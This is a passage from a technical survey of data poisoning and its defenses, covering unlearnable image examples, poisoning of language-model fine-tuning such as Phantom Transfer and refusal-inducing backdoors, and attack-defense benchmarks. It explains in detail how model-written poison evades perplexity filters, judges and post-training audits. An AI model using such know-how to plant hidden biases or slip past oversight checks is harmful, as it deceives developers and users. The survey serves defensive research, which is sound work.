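Clean training data helps the trainer far more. When only 80% of the images carried robust error-minimizing noise, with radii of 8 and 4, accuracy was 88.1%. A network trained on the clean 20% alone reached 79.4%, so the poisoned images were still useful to the trainer. The pattern was the same for ADVIN, with 80.6% for the mixture and 74.0% for the clean images alone. Robust error-minimizing noise protected the images better when the trainer's radius was only 2. Accuracy was then 83.0% for the mixture and 83.4% for the clean images alone, so the trainer gained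 nothing from the 40,000 poisoned images.

In all these cases, the attacker must publish one set of perturbations before the trainer chooses a defense. A trainer with a few hundred trusted images can then try several radii, filters and architectures and keep whichever does best, though each attempt requires another round of adversarial training.

### Pretrained networks and the state of the evidence in 2026

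A trainer may not need adversarial training to get around older unlearnable examples. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of ways to protect images, describes using pretrained networks instead. A network that has already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs has useful features, and fine-tuning can build on those rather than on the noise.

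For someone who wants to protect published photographs, pretrained networks are arguably a bigger problem than adversarial training. They are freely available, and starting from one normally saves computing time and improves accuracy, whereas adversarial training is slow and makes the model worse. Almost all the experiments on the attacks in this section used networks trained from scratch.

BAIT, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is designed to make noise that still works on pretrained networks. MI-UE, from the same conference, is named after mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The survey places MI-UE and Wen and colleagues' attack among methods that limit the reusable features a model can extract from the protected images. It classifies MI-UE as non-adaptive, but lists BAIT, robust and stable error-minimizing noise, and Wen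 and colleagues' attack as somewhat resistant to changes in the training procedure.

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* mentions a finding that small changes to a network's weights, made after it has been trained on unlearnable data, can restore its performance. A method called PUE tries to make the protection withstand such changes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have validated most image protections, including those outside this field, mainly against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all. Evidence from outside controlled benchmarks is scarce. They also want evaluations to measure how much extra data, computation or adaptation a trainer needs to get a usable model from protected images.

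## Language-model fine-tuning on poisons that read as ordinary text

Companies often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The examples are usually prompts paired with responses, which may come from contractors, public datasets or other models. An attacker who supplies some of the examples can change how the model answers. Defenders of text models, like defenders of image classifiers, use the training loss, usually in a form called perplexity.

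### From loss to perplexity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text of $T$ tokens is the average cross-entropy of these predictions:

$$\ell(\theta;w)=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(w_t\,|\,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Because perplexity rises with loss, sorting texts by either one under the same model gives the same order.

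Filters differ mainly in which model computes the score. A perplexity filter normally uses a pretrained model that has never seen the suspect data, so the poison can't distort the scores as it could in Koh and colleagues' experiments, but it detects only odd text. A loss filter uses the model being fine-tuned, so it can also detect a normal sentence paired with the wrong answer.

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) tested an early loss-based defense in which people inspect the training examples with the highest perplexity. This method quickly found some of the poison, but finding most of it required reading a large part of the training data.

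### Why model-written poison gets through

Perplexity is good for detecting strings nobody would write. Attackers can avoid such strings by having a language model write the poison. A model mostly picks tokens to which it assigns high probability, and models trained on similar text usually assign similar probabilities, so one model's output tends to have low perplexity under another.

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased responses written this way had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for benign ones. A filter that removes the highest-perplexity responses would therefore mostly remove clean data. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) also found lower average perplexity for poisoned inputs than for clean ones, but in that case because the poisoned inputs repeated an earlier instruction,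 and repeated text is easy to predict.

Other poisons overlap with clean text. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) compared 100 poisoned reasoning traces, in which a model writes out its steps, with 100 clean ones. A threshold that caught 15% of the poison also removed 18% of the clean traces, which is worse than picking at random. For *PoisonedParrot* (2025), an attack that makes a model reproduce copyrighted text, any threshold that removed most of the poison also removed most of the clean samples.

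Given the gap between 7.8 and 14.1, a defender could instead discard the examples with the lowest scores. That could work when people wrote the clean data. When models wrote much of it, as is now common, the filter would also discard many clean examples.

### A loss filter that worked at the right moment

The best result for loss filtering comes from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). The attack taught a three-billion-parameter model to treat any text that mentions James Bond as positive, using 100 falsely labeled examples among roughly 5,000. The defender trained for two epochs, then discarded the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, which removed half the poison. After retraining, the model misjudged 35.2% of negative texts about Bond, compared with 92.8% after ten epochs of training without the filter. Validation accuracy fell by 3.0%.

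As with mislabeled images, the loss on these examples stays high only until the model memorizes them, so the defense depended heavily on when the losses were measured. A defender using losses from before fine-tuning would have had to discard 22.4% of the data to remove half the poison. With losses from after six epochs, the defender would have had to discard 53.2%, which is no better than discarding examples at random.

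*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested the same filter against an attack that makes a model refuse to help certain groups or discuss certain topics. Poison made up 1% of 10,000 examples. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, again about as much as random removal would. The paper attributes this to safety training, which has already taught the model to refuse and so makes refusals easy to learn. In a separate test on 100 prompts, learning to refuse took smaller updates than learning new answers.

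The explanation is plausible, but the filtering test doesn't establish it because the model had already trained for six epochs. By that point, the 2023 filter had also stopped working, even against false labels. Losses from the first or second epoch would give a fairer test.

### Conspicuous poison is still easy to remove

Filters work better when the attacker doesn't try to make the poison look natural. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted poison of this kind in pretraining data, and an off-the-shelf text-quality classifier flagged every poisoned sample. The paper suggests that a perplexity filter would also work, but its evidence for that is weaker. The poison's average perplexity was 8.6, which isn't high in itself, although perplexities from different models and datasets aren't directly comparable.

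*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a perplexity defense called ONION on backdoors in Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. ONION deletes individual words that make the rest of a text look improbable, and is mainly meant to clean inputs at test time. On one of four question-answering datasets, it cut the success rates of three attacks with inserted trigger words or sentences to between 1% and 6%. A fourth attack, whose trigger is a biblical writing style, still succeeded 93% of the time, because no single word reveals it. On the other three datasets, ten of 12 attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. ONION also lowered accuracy by 8 to 25 points.

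Their own filter removes examples whose loss gradient is spread unusually evenly over many directions. It reduced attack success to zero in all 16 tests. However, on the one dataset where ONION had worked, over 40% of the examples the filter flagged were clean. Every attack in these tests made the model add the same message with a malicious link to its answers, so we can't tell how the filter would handle poison whose responses look normal.

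### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) studies poison that reads as ordinary text and gives a model a favorable attitude toward a chosen person, institution or country. The training data consists of short answers that another language model wrote to everyday instructions. The answers don't openly praise the target, and a typical one describes an API as "a software intermediary."

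The four targets in the main experiments were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B for these experiments, and added Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B in later tests. They measured success by asking each model 50 versions of a question about its favorite religion, president, leader or country and counting how often it named the target.

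Models trained on text from Gemma-3 named the target 51% of the time on average, and those trained on text from GPT-4.1 did so 37% of the time. After training on clean data, the rate was below 1%. The effect crosses between model families. By contrast, subliminal learning, a related effect in which a model picks up a trait from apparently unrelated data, usually requires the model that writes the data and the one trained on it to be closely related.

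### Eleven defenses, none of them based on loss

None of the 11 defenses tested in *Phantom Transfer* used loss or perplexity, so the paper's results apply to loss-based defenses only by analogy.

Draganov and colleagues tested six of the defenses on all four main models. One was a control that discarded a random 10% of the data. Two filters looked for words that were unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset, and two used a language model to judge each sample. Each type had an "oracle" version, in which the word filter had a clean copy of the dataset for comparison and the judge had a full description of the attack and its target. The sixth defense had another model paraphrase every response. The table gives average success over 16 combinations of model and target, all with text from Gemma-3.

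| Defense | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 53% |
| Language-model judge | 53% |
| Language-model judge, oracle | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every response | 36% |

Random removal shouldn't help the attacker, so the five-point rise after it is a rough measure of the noise. By that standard, only paraphrasing made a clear difference. It removed about a third of the effect, though Draganov and colleagues call the reduction marginal.

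They tried the other five defenses on GPT-4.1 Mini only. Four look for outliers or clusters in a numerical summary of each sample's meaning, and the attack still succeeded against them at rates between 30% and 82%. The fifth was a classifier trained on actual poison for all four targets, which no real defender would have. It classified 40% of held-out samples correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among five classes. After it filtered the data, the attack still succeeded for three targets, at rates of 34% to 56%, but the rate for Stalin, the target the classifier recognized best, fell from 65% to zero. The smaller dataset doesn't explain the drop, since the filtered UK data was less than half the size and still had an effect.

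Both the word filters and the judges caught every sample of an older backdoor that uses a made-up trigger word, but none of them flagged more than 6% of the *Phantom Transfer* samples, about the same rate as on clean data.

The setup also limits what any filter could achieve. Every sample in the main datasets came from the biased model, so whatever a filter keeps is still poisoned, as with fully perturbed image datasets. The results suggest that the effect does not depend on a few telltale samples, but they are weaker evidence about whether a filter could pick out poison in a mostly clean dataset.

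A loss filter would probably do no better. The answers are fluent and mostly correct, so there is no obvious reason for their loss to be high. They also lack the fixed trigger that makes the loss on many backdoored images fall early. Many are only a few words long, so their perplexity depends heavily on one or two tokens, which would make the scores noisy. Computing the losses on the published datasets would test this prediction and take little compute.

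### When the effect weakened

The attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the dataset rather than the number of poisoned samples. Using 2,000 poisoned samples with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as using 4,000 with 6,000. A defender can therefore weaken the attack by adding clean data, but needs a large supply from a trusted source. Some backdoors, however, need only a roughly constant number of poisoned samples, regardless of dataset size.

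Answers to questions with only a few reasonable responses, such as arithmetic, were also less effective as poison than answers to open-ended questions. With 5,000 samples about Catholicism, the success rate was above 50% for the most open-ended prompts and below 20% for moderately open-ended ones.

Results also varied widely between targets and models. In a test with 30 public figures, the largest model, Gemma-3 27B, named 11 of them at least ten percentage points more often after training. It named George Orwell, Pablo Picasso and several others as often as before. Text from GPT-4.1 almost never produced a preference for Stalin, perhaps because the model resisted taking on that attitude. Among the later models, the rate for Reagan ranged from 6% for Gemma-4 to 96% for Qwen3.

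### Audits after training

Draganov and colleagues recommend adding post-training audits and white-box methods to data-level defenses. White-box methods examine the model's internal workings, for example by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. They also want developers to track where their data comes from.

The paper's own evidence for audits is mixed, and it includes no tests of white-box methods. When models were asked directly about their loyalties and favorite things, a judge reported a problem in every test of the pro-Reagan models and in 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. The judge was much worse at identifying the problem. Petri, a tool in which one language model interrogates another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

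Audits did even worse on a version of the attack in which the preference appears only when the prompt mentions a particular subject, which an auditor may not know to bring up. Direct questions raised suspicion in 0% to 20% of tests for three of the four models and in 80% for Gemma-3, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model.

### Is the poison really hidden?

Much the same team had described an earlier version of the attack in an AI Alignment Forum post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (draganover, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025). They acknowledged that their text still contained faint associations with the target, such as frequent use of "forging ahead" in the pro-Stalin data.

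One commenter argued that this made the effect "subtle generalization" rather than subliminal learning. If the signal lies in ordinary associations that many models share, another model should be able to detect it, which may be impossible if only one model family responds to the signal. The commenter also expected ordinary training data to dilute the effect, and the later experiments on clean data partly support this.

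Another commenter tested the first claim by showing Claude Opus 4.5 a description of the attack and 1,000 samples from each dataset. The model identified New York, Stalin and the UK but missed Catholicism and Reagan. When the researchers gave Claude only a general warning about poisoning, it identified one of those three. The first commenter then became less optimistic about simple monitors. Others in the discussion of *Subliminal Learning Across Models* asked for control runs on clean data. The team added these runs, which showed no such preferences.

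Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, later found a signal by looking at whole datasets instead of single samples. They convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, subtract the average vector of clean answers to the same prompt, and average the result over the dataset. They then list the 20 words closest to this average and check whether any relate to the target.

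The list pointed to the right target 97% of the time and to a given wrong one 7% of the time when the clean answers came from the same model that wrote the poison. When they came from other models, which is more realistic, the best version's rates were 57% and 11%. The listed words often reveal only a general category, such as religion, and don't show whether the data favors or opposes the target. Jürß and Liò tested only fully poisoned datasets with one target each, and their method flags poisoning but doesn't remove any data.

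Loss might also be more useful when averaged over a whole dataset. Let $p(w)$ be the probability that an ordinary model gives to a text $w$, and $q(w)$ the probability from the same model when it favors the target. Over texts written by the second model, the expected difference is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\ln q(w)-\ln p(w)\big]=D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\;\ge\;0$$

The difference may be tiny or negative for any one answer, but the average over 50,000 answers could still be noticeable. The defender would have to guess the target and have a model similar to the attacker's, and removing the more obvious samples would shrink the average difference. Neither *Phantom Transfer* nor Jürß and Liò tested such a comparison.

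## Benchmarks that ran attacks and defenses under the same conditions

Researchers who propose an attack or a defense usually choose their own models, data and training settings, so published success rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the methods. For example, two laboratories measured success rates of 0.4% and 99.92% for the same attack against the same loss-based backdoor defense. *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark for backdoor research, warns that varied settings can lead to "misleading, biased, or even false conclusions." Testing many methods under one set of rules removes this source of variation, but it doesn't make the attacks adaptive.

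### Four attacks with four sets of conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, examined four attacks on image classifiers:

- Feature collision alters training images so that a network's features for them nearly match those of the target image.
- Convex polytope surrounds the target with poisons in feature space.
- The clean-label backdoor makes training images harder to recognize, then adds a small patch that the network can rely on instead.
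- The hidden-trigger backdoor gives training images the features of a picture that carries a patch, without showing the patch itself.

The original experiments on CIFAR-10 had little in common. The last three rows of the table describe the main experiments that Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated, and the other rows cover everything in the original papers.

| | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
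|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam | Adam | SGD | SGD |
| Random crops and flips | No | No | Yes | No |
| Normalized pixel values | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Smallest perturbation radius | No fixed limit | 25.5 | 8 | 16 |
| Victim's network | AlexNet variant | ResNet-18 | Narrow ResNet | AlexNet variant |
| Poisoned images | 50 of 50,000 | 5 of 500 | 500 of 50,000 | 800 of 50,000 |
| Pretraining on the same images | Yes | Yes | No pretraining | Yes |

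AlexNet is an old design that few developers would use now. The overlap with the pretraining data also makes the tests unrealistic, because transfer learning normally adapts a network to images it hasn't seen. In the feature-collision experiment, the attacker could in effect alter the training data only for the last few epochs.

Some of the poisons described as "clean-label" were also visibly altered. Without a firm limit on pixel changes, feature collision made a picture of a cat unrecognizable.

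### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated each attack's original conditions, using random targets and 100 trials, and then changed one condition at a time. The table gives attack success rates.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting, recreated | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
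| SGD, normalization, crops and flips | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Perturbation radius of 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pretraining on CIFAR-100 instead | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

Two figures don't change because the original experiments already met the condition. The convex polytope experiment used a ResNet-18 victim, and the clean-label backdoor experiment attacked a different architecture from the one used to craft the poison. With 100 trials, the standard error is at most five percentage points, so most of the drops are too large to be due to chance.

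Schwarzschild and colleagues say that SGD makes models significantly harder to poison, but their results are mixed. When they added normalization, crops and flips but kept Adam as the optimizer, the attack success rate fell to 42% for feature collision and 37% for convex polytope. Switching to SGD lowered the rate further only for convex polytope. The paper gives that lower rate as both 12% and 19.09%, but either would be a large drop from 37%.

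A targeted attack may also fail if the target looks slightly different from the attacker's copy. When the experimenters flipped the target image horizontally, the success rate fell to 7% for feature collision and 40% for convex polytope. A flip is a milder change than the one Cinà and colleagues raised, in which the stop sign is photographed from an unknown angle.

Keeping the poisoned fraction fixed doesn't make tests comparable, because dataset size can reverse the ranking of attacks. At 1% poison, convex polytope succeeded every time with five poisons among 500 images, but only 26% of the time with 500 among all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92% between the same two settings.

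Even the picture on a backdoor's patch affected its success rate. The clean-label backdoor's rate fell from 86% to 2% when the experimenters replaced its patch with the other backdoor's, resized to fit.

### The common protocol and its results

In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues limited every attack to a perturbation radius of 8 and gave them all the same randomly drawn targets and starting images. Victims trained with SGD, normalization, and random crops and flips. In the transfer-learning tests on CIFAR-10, the victim took a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. When the victim trained from scratch, the attacker could poison 500 of 50,000 images.

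To judge whether such budgets are realistic, they searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Depending on the class, the most common source supplied 5 to 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who controlled one popular source might therefore poison about a tenth of a class, which would be 0.01% of the images in a dataset with a thousand classes.

The benchmark added two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and the gradient matching of *Witches' Brew*. On CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials against ResNet-18, 25% against the compact MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG-11. None of the other five attacks averaged above 3%.

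Bullseye Polytope was the strongest attack in transfer learning, with an 85% success rate, but only if the attacker had the victim's pretrained network. Against other networks it succeeded 8.5% of the time. When victims trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, it succeeded more often than gradient matching, 44% to 32%, but with 25 trials each, the difference may be due to chance.

The attacks' ranking also depended on the number of poisons. With 50 poisons among the 2,500 transfer-learning images, feature collision and convex polytope were about equal, at 23% and 24%. With 250, they reached 93% and 49%.

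These results predate stronger attacks such as sharpness-aware poisoning, so they are mostly of historical interest. The hidden-trigger backdoor's transfer-learning rate is also inconsistent, at 10% in the main results and 2% in the appendix. The benchmark compares only attacks, with no defenses beyond ordinary augmentation.

### APBench

*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) did the same for availability poisons and included defenses. It tests nine attacks on supervised learning and two on contrastive learning against eight defenses and four common kinds of augmentation. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The main tests use ResNet-18 and perturb every training image.

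Five of the attacks have come up already: error-minimizing noise, its robust version, noise from a trained generator network, noise that lowers the loss under a finished network, and features of a wrong class. The other four are:

- Neural tangent generalization attacks replace the surrogate network with a statistical approximation of how a network trains.
- Linearly separable poisons overlay faint colored blocks that even a linear classifier can tell apart.
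- Autoregressive poisons fill the image with noise in which earlier pixels determine later ones.
- The one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel, by any amount.

The last three need no surrogate at all.

Most of the defenses try to destroy the noise before or during training. AVATAR adds random noise to each image, then restores the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Others compress the images, and UEraser applies heavy augmentation.

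### How compression and UEraser work

Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, proposed compression as a defense and reported that it worked against 12 poisoning methods. Their three forms of compression all discard information that a person barely needs to recognize the picture:

- Grayscale conversion replaces a pixel's three color values with one brightness value, so noise that consists mainly of color differences disappears.
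- Bit-depth reduction allows only a few levels per color. With the two bits used in APBench there are four levels, and a change of 8 brightness steps usually leaves a pixel at the same one.
- JPEG compression describes each small block of the image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds away the weak ones. APBench uses a quality setting of 10, which removes most fine detail.

The trainer compresses the images once and then trains as usual. The method doesn't use the training loss, so an attacker who has only manipulated losses hasn't prepared for it.

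UEraser does use the loss. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, designed it as adversarial training with a different kind of search. For each poisoned image $\tilde x_i$, the trainer draws $K$ random transformations $T_{i1},\dots,T_{iK}$ and trains on the result with the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{1\le k\le K}\;\ell\big(\theta;\,T_{ik}(\tilde x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

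With $K=5$, this closely resembles MaxUp. Each transformation applies uneven, cloud-like changes in brightness and contrast, shuffles the color channels, and adds an ordinary augmentation such as a crop. The transformations can change pixel values by far more than 8 steps while keeping the picture recognizable.

Most of the benefit against error-minimizing noise came from the transformations rather than from selecting for high loss. The network reached 21.2% accuracy without a defense, 90.8% with one random transformation per image, and 93.4% when the trainer instead used the one with the highest loss out of five for the first 50 epochs. All three kinds of transformation were necessary, since brightness and contrast changes alone gave 29.5%.

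The search mattered more for the colored-block poisons. Accuracy was 84.9% with single transformations and 91.8% with UEraser-Max, which used the highest-loss transformation throughout 200 epochs.

### Adversarial training against compression and augmentation

The table gives APBench's accuracy results on clean CIFAR-10 test images. Ordinary training on unpoisoned data reached 94.3%. Adversarial training used a radius of 8, the same as the poison's radius in the first six attacks.

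| Poison | No defense | Grayscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | AVATAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from a trained generator | 15.2% | 85.6% | 83.6% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 76.9% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 20.8% | 92.0% | 80.7% | 93.6% | 75.6% | 82.5% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 17.5% | 92.3% | 85.4% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 77.5% |
| Loss lowered under a finished network | 70.4% | 63.4% | 85.2% | 88.4% | 85.9% | 81.5% |
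| Neural tangent generalization | 22.8% | 70.4% | 68.7% | 86.8% | 86.2% | 69.7% |
| Features of a wrong class | 6.3% | 11.0% | 84.1% | 79.1% | 87.8% | 79.9% |
| Linearly separable blocks | 13.1% | 64.7% | 80.1% | 92.8% | 76.9% | 81.4% |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.7% | 35.2% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 88.6% | 81.2% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 14.7% | 19.9% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 66.2% | 15.0% |

JPEG compression did better than adversarial training against six of the nine poisons. It averaged 81% and adversarial training averaged 72%, but the one-pixel shortcut accounts for most of that gap. Over the other eight poisons, the averages were 82% and 79%. The one-pixel shortcut can change its pixel by much more than 8 steps, so the upper bound for adversarial training doesn't apply to it. JPEG also takes far less computing time.

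For a trainer who doesn't know the attack, the worst result in each column matters as well as the average. UEraser-Max had the highest average, 88%, and never fell below 78%. Grayscale conversion nearly undid two of the poisons but was almost useless against the wrong-class features.

UEraser's lead calls for some caution because the same five researchers created both the defense and the benchmark. The benchmark also trained UEraser-Max for 300 epochs, compared with 200 for adversarial training and 60 for mixup. In *Learning the Unlearnable*, UEraser-Max scored 92.1% against error-minimizing noise after 200 epochs and 95.2% after 300, so longer training probably accounts for some of its advantage.

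The two papers also report different results for simpler methods. Mixup reached 58.5% against error-minimizing noise in *Learning the Unlearnable* and 31.1% in APBench. Within *Learning the Unlearnable*, ordinary training on images altered to lower their loss under an already trained network gives 72.1% in one table and 23.7% in another. Small differences between the papers mean very little when results vary this much within one of them.

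### Rankings that changed with the setting

Larger perturbations widened adversarial training's narrow lead over JPEG for two of the poisons. When Qin and colleagues doubled the radius of error-minimizing noise to 16, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 56.0% with JPEG and from 82.5% to 77.8% with adversarial training. Stronger colored blocks cut JPEG's accuracy to 42.8% and left adversarial training's at 77.9%. Against stronger autoregressive noise, UEraser-Max fell from first place to third at 68.4%, behind JPEG at 78.2% and adversarial training at 70.1%.

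Results also depended on the dataset. Grayscale conversion worked very well against robust error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10, but reached only 19.6% accuracy on the house numbers, where JPEG reached 90.6% and narrowly beat UEraser-Max. On the ImageNet subset, every defense left accuracy far below the 72.4% of clean training. The best result there against error-minimizing noise was 44.1%, with UEraser-Max. Against the colored blocks, JPEG did slightly worse than no defense.

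Adversarial training is missing from the comparisons on these other datasets, so JPEG's advantage over it is established only for CIFAR-10.

The ranking of the defenses could also change with the network. Against autoregressive noise, UEraser-Max was slightly ahead of AVATAR on ResNet-18 but five points behind on the larger ResNet-50. AVATAR was the best defense against the two poisons for contrastive learning, reaching 82% to 84%, compared with 65% to 68% for JPEG. Qin and colleagues have since added two vision transformers to their code.

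All networks in the main comparison were trained from scratch. In *Learning the Unlearnable*, fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18 on data with error-minimizing noise gave about 66% accuracy without a defense and about 95% with UEraser. A benchmark that started from pretrained networks might therefore find smaller differences between defenses.

### Were compression and UEraser tested adaptively?

The papers that introduced the two defenses tested them against adaptive poisons, but APBench did not. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* describes a poison built to survive grayscale conversion. It defeated grayscale but not JPEG, and the researchers expect better adaptive poisons to get past compression. The test therefore shows that a trainer can switch to another form of compression when an attacker has adapted to one, but it provides less evidence about an attacker who prepares for JPEG.

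Research on backdoors provides some evidence that attackers can prepare for compression. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) found that a trigger designed to survive compression withstood further JPEG compression much better than invisible triggers that were not. A backdoor needs only one recognizable signal to survive compression, and availability poisoning has a different aim, so the result may not carry over to it.

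For UEraser, Qin and colleagues adapted error-minimizing noise by applying the defense's transformations while crafting it:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\theta;\,T_{\text{adv}}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $T_{\text{adv}}$ is UEraser's loss-maximizing augmentation. The most effective version of the attack combined the brightness and contrast changes with the color shuffling, and lowered accuracy under UEraser from 93.4% to 89.1%. When the third kind of transformation was added, accuracy was 90.8%. Qin and colleagues conclude that UEraser is hard to defeat even for an attacker who knows the transformations.

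However, the adapted noise was weak even without a defense. When the attacker used all three kinds of transformation, an undefended network reached 44.3% accuracy, about twice the accuracy with the original noise. Perhaps no noise of radius 8 can work under such heavy augmentation, or perhaps such noise exists but the optimizer failed to find it. The surrogate's final loss on the transformed images would help distinguish these explanations, since a high loss would mean that the attacker never found a shortcut that worked under augmentation.

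Liu, Xu and colleagues later strengthened noise for adversarial training by replacing the worst-case perturbations in the crafting procedure with random ones. Replacing $T_{\text{adv}}$ with random draws might help here too.

An attacker also needs to prepare for relatively few kinds of transformation. Dang and colleagues criticize UEraser for relying on a small, hand-picked set and propose an automated search over a broader set, partly to withstand adaptive poisons.

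### Inconsistent tests in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or organizations train one model together by sending updates instead of their data. An attacker can poison the data on one device or send a manipulated update. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that researchers mostly evaluated attacks and defenses in isolation, with inconsistent configurations and few methods for comparison.

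Research on the two kinds of attack was also largely separate. Of seven earlier surveys that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, four evaluated data poisoning, one evaluated manipulated updates, and two evaluated neither. None compared results across different federated training algorithms. A server could face either kind of attack, so a defense tested on only one may leave it exposed to the other. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark puts 15 attacks and 17 defenses in one framework.

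### Some targets are much harder to poison than others

Even with consistent settings, researchers must choose which results to average. They normally pick targets at random and report the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argue that this hides the worst case. They ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes, aiming each image at all nine wrong classes. They used a 1% poison budget and tested each combination of image and wrong class on eight victim networks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded every time for 58.67% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%.

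To predict which targets are hard, they train networks on clean data and count how often these classify the target correctly. With $M$ training runs of $N$ epochs each, the score is

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\big]$$

where $f_{m,n}$ is the network from run $m$ after epoch $n$, $x_t$ is the target and $y_t$ is its true class. EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 runs of 40 epochs. An image that networks classify correctly from early on gets a score near 1.

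Xu and colleagues then attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each class, for a total of 72,000 attacks. For planes, the attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on high-scoring images and 93.83% of the time on low-scoring ones. The final network's confidence could not replace EPA, since in one test images with confidence above 0.99 had success rates of 47% or 91% depending on their EPA.

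The gap between high-scoring and low-scoring targets depends on how much poison the attacker uses. For dogs, 1% poison succeeded 96% of the time against high scorers and 99% of the time against low scorers. With 0.1% poison, the rates were 26% and 66%.

However, the score is better at separating extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with attack success was only −0.144 for gradient matching (about 2% of the variation) and −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope. The score failed on Tiny ImageNet, where, for one wrong class, gradient matching succeeded more often against high-scoring images (66%) than low-scoring ones (25%). Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class.

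Some low-scoring images may also count as successes even without poisoning. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and wrong class, the clean network already predicted the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations from a later analysis but don't mention removing them from the main comparison.

That later analysis uses two measures to estimate difficulty separately for each wrong class. The first is the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean network assign the attacker's label to the target. The second estimates how much poison is needed to reach the resulting parameters, using Lu, Kamath and Yu's threshold. For each true class, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest wrong class for the attacker with the hardest. Each measure ranked the pair correctly for eight of the ten classes.

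They recommend testing attacks on the hardest targets. For a defense, the worst case is an easy target, because an attacker who is free to choose will pick one. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every target has a small risk or that one in twenty is always vulnerable. In the second case, 20 random targets would include no vulnerable ones 36% of the time. The zero successes in Geiping and colleagues' adaptive test, which used 20 random targets, are therefore less reassuring for someone who has an easy target to protect.

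### What a fixed set of attacks can't test

Schwarzschild and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as relatively unexplored, and none of the attacks in their benchmark targets a particular defense. APBench describes only two of its attacks, robust error-minimizing noise and the one-pixel shortcut, as targeting a particular defense, and both target adversarial training. No attack in APBench is designed to counter JPEG, AVATAR or UEraser. Adversarial training therefore faced a harder test than these defenses, which partly explains its lower ranking.

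A benchmark may test an attack against a different version of the defense than the one it was designed for. The robust noise in *APBench* has a radius of 8 and was designed for a trainer with a radius of 4, but the benchmark's trainer uses 8. Adversarial training then reached 77.5% accuracy. In *Learning the Unlearnable*, where the trainer did use a radius of 4, it reached 49.2%. Zhu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on mutual information, also say that such poisons fail when the trainer uses a larger radius, and they test their own poison against several trainer radii.

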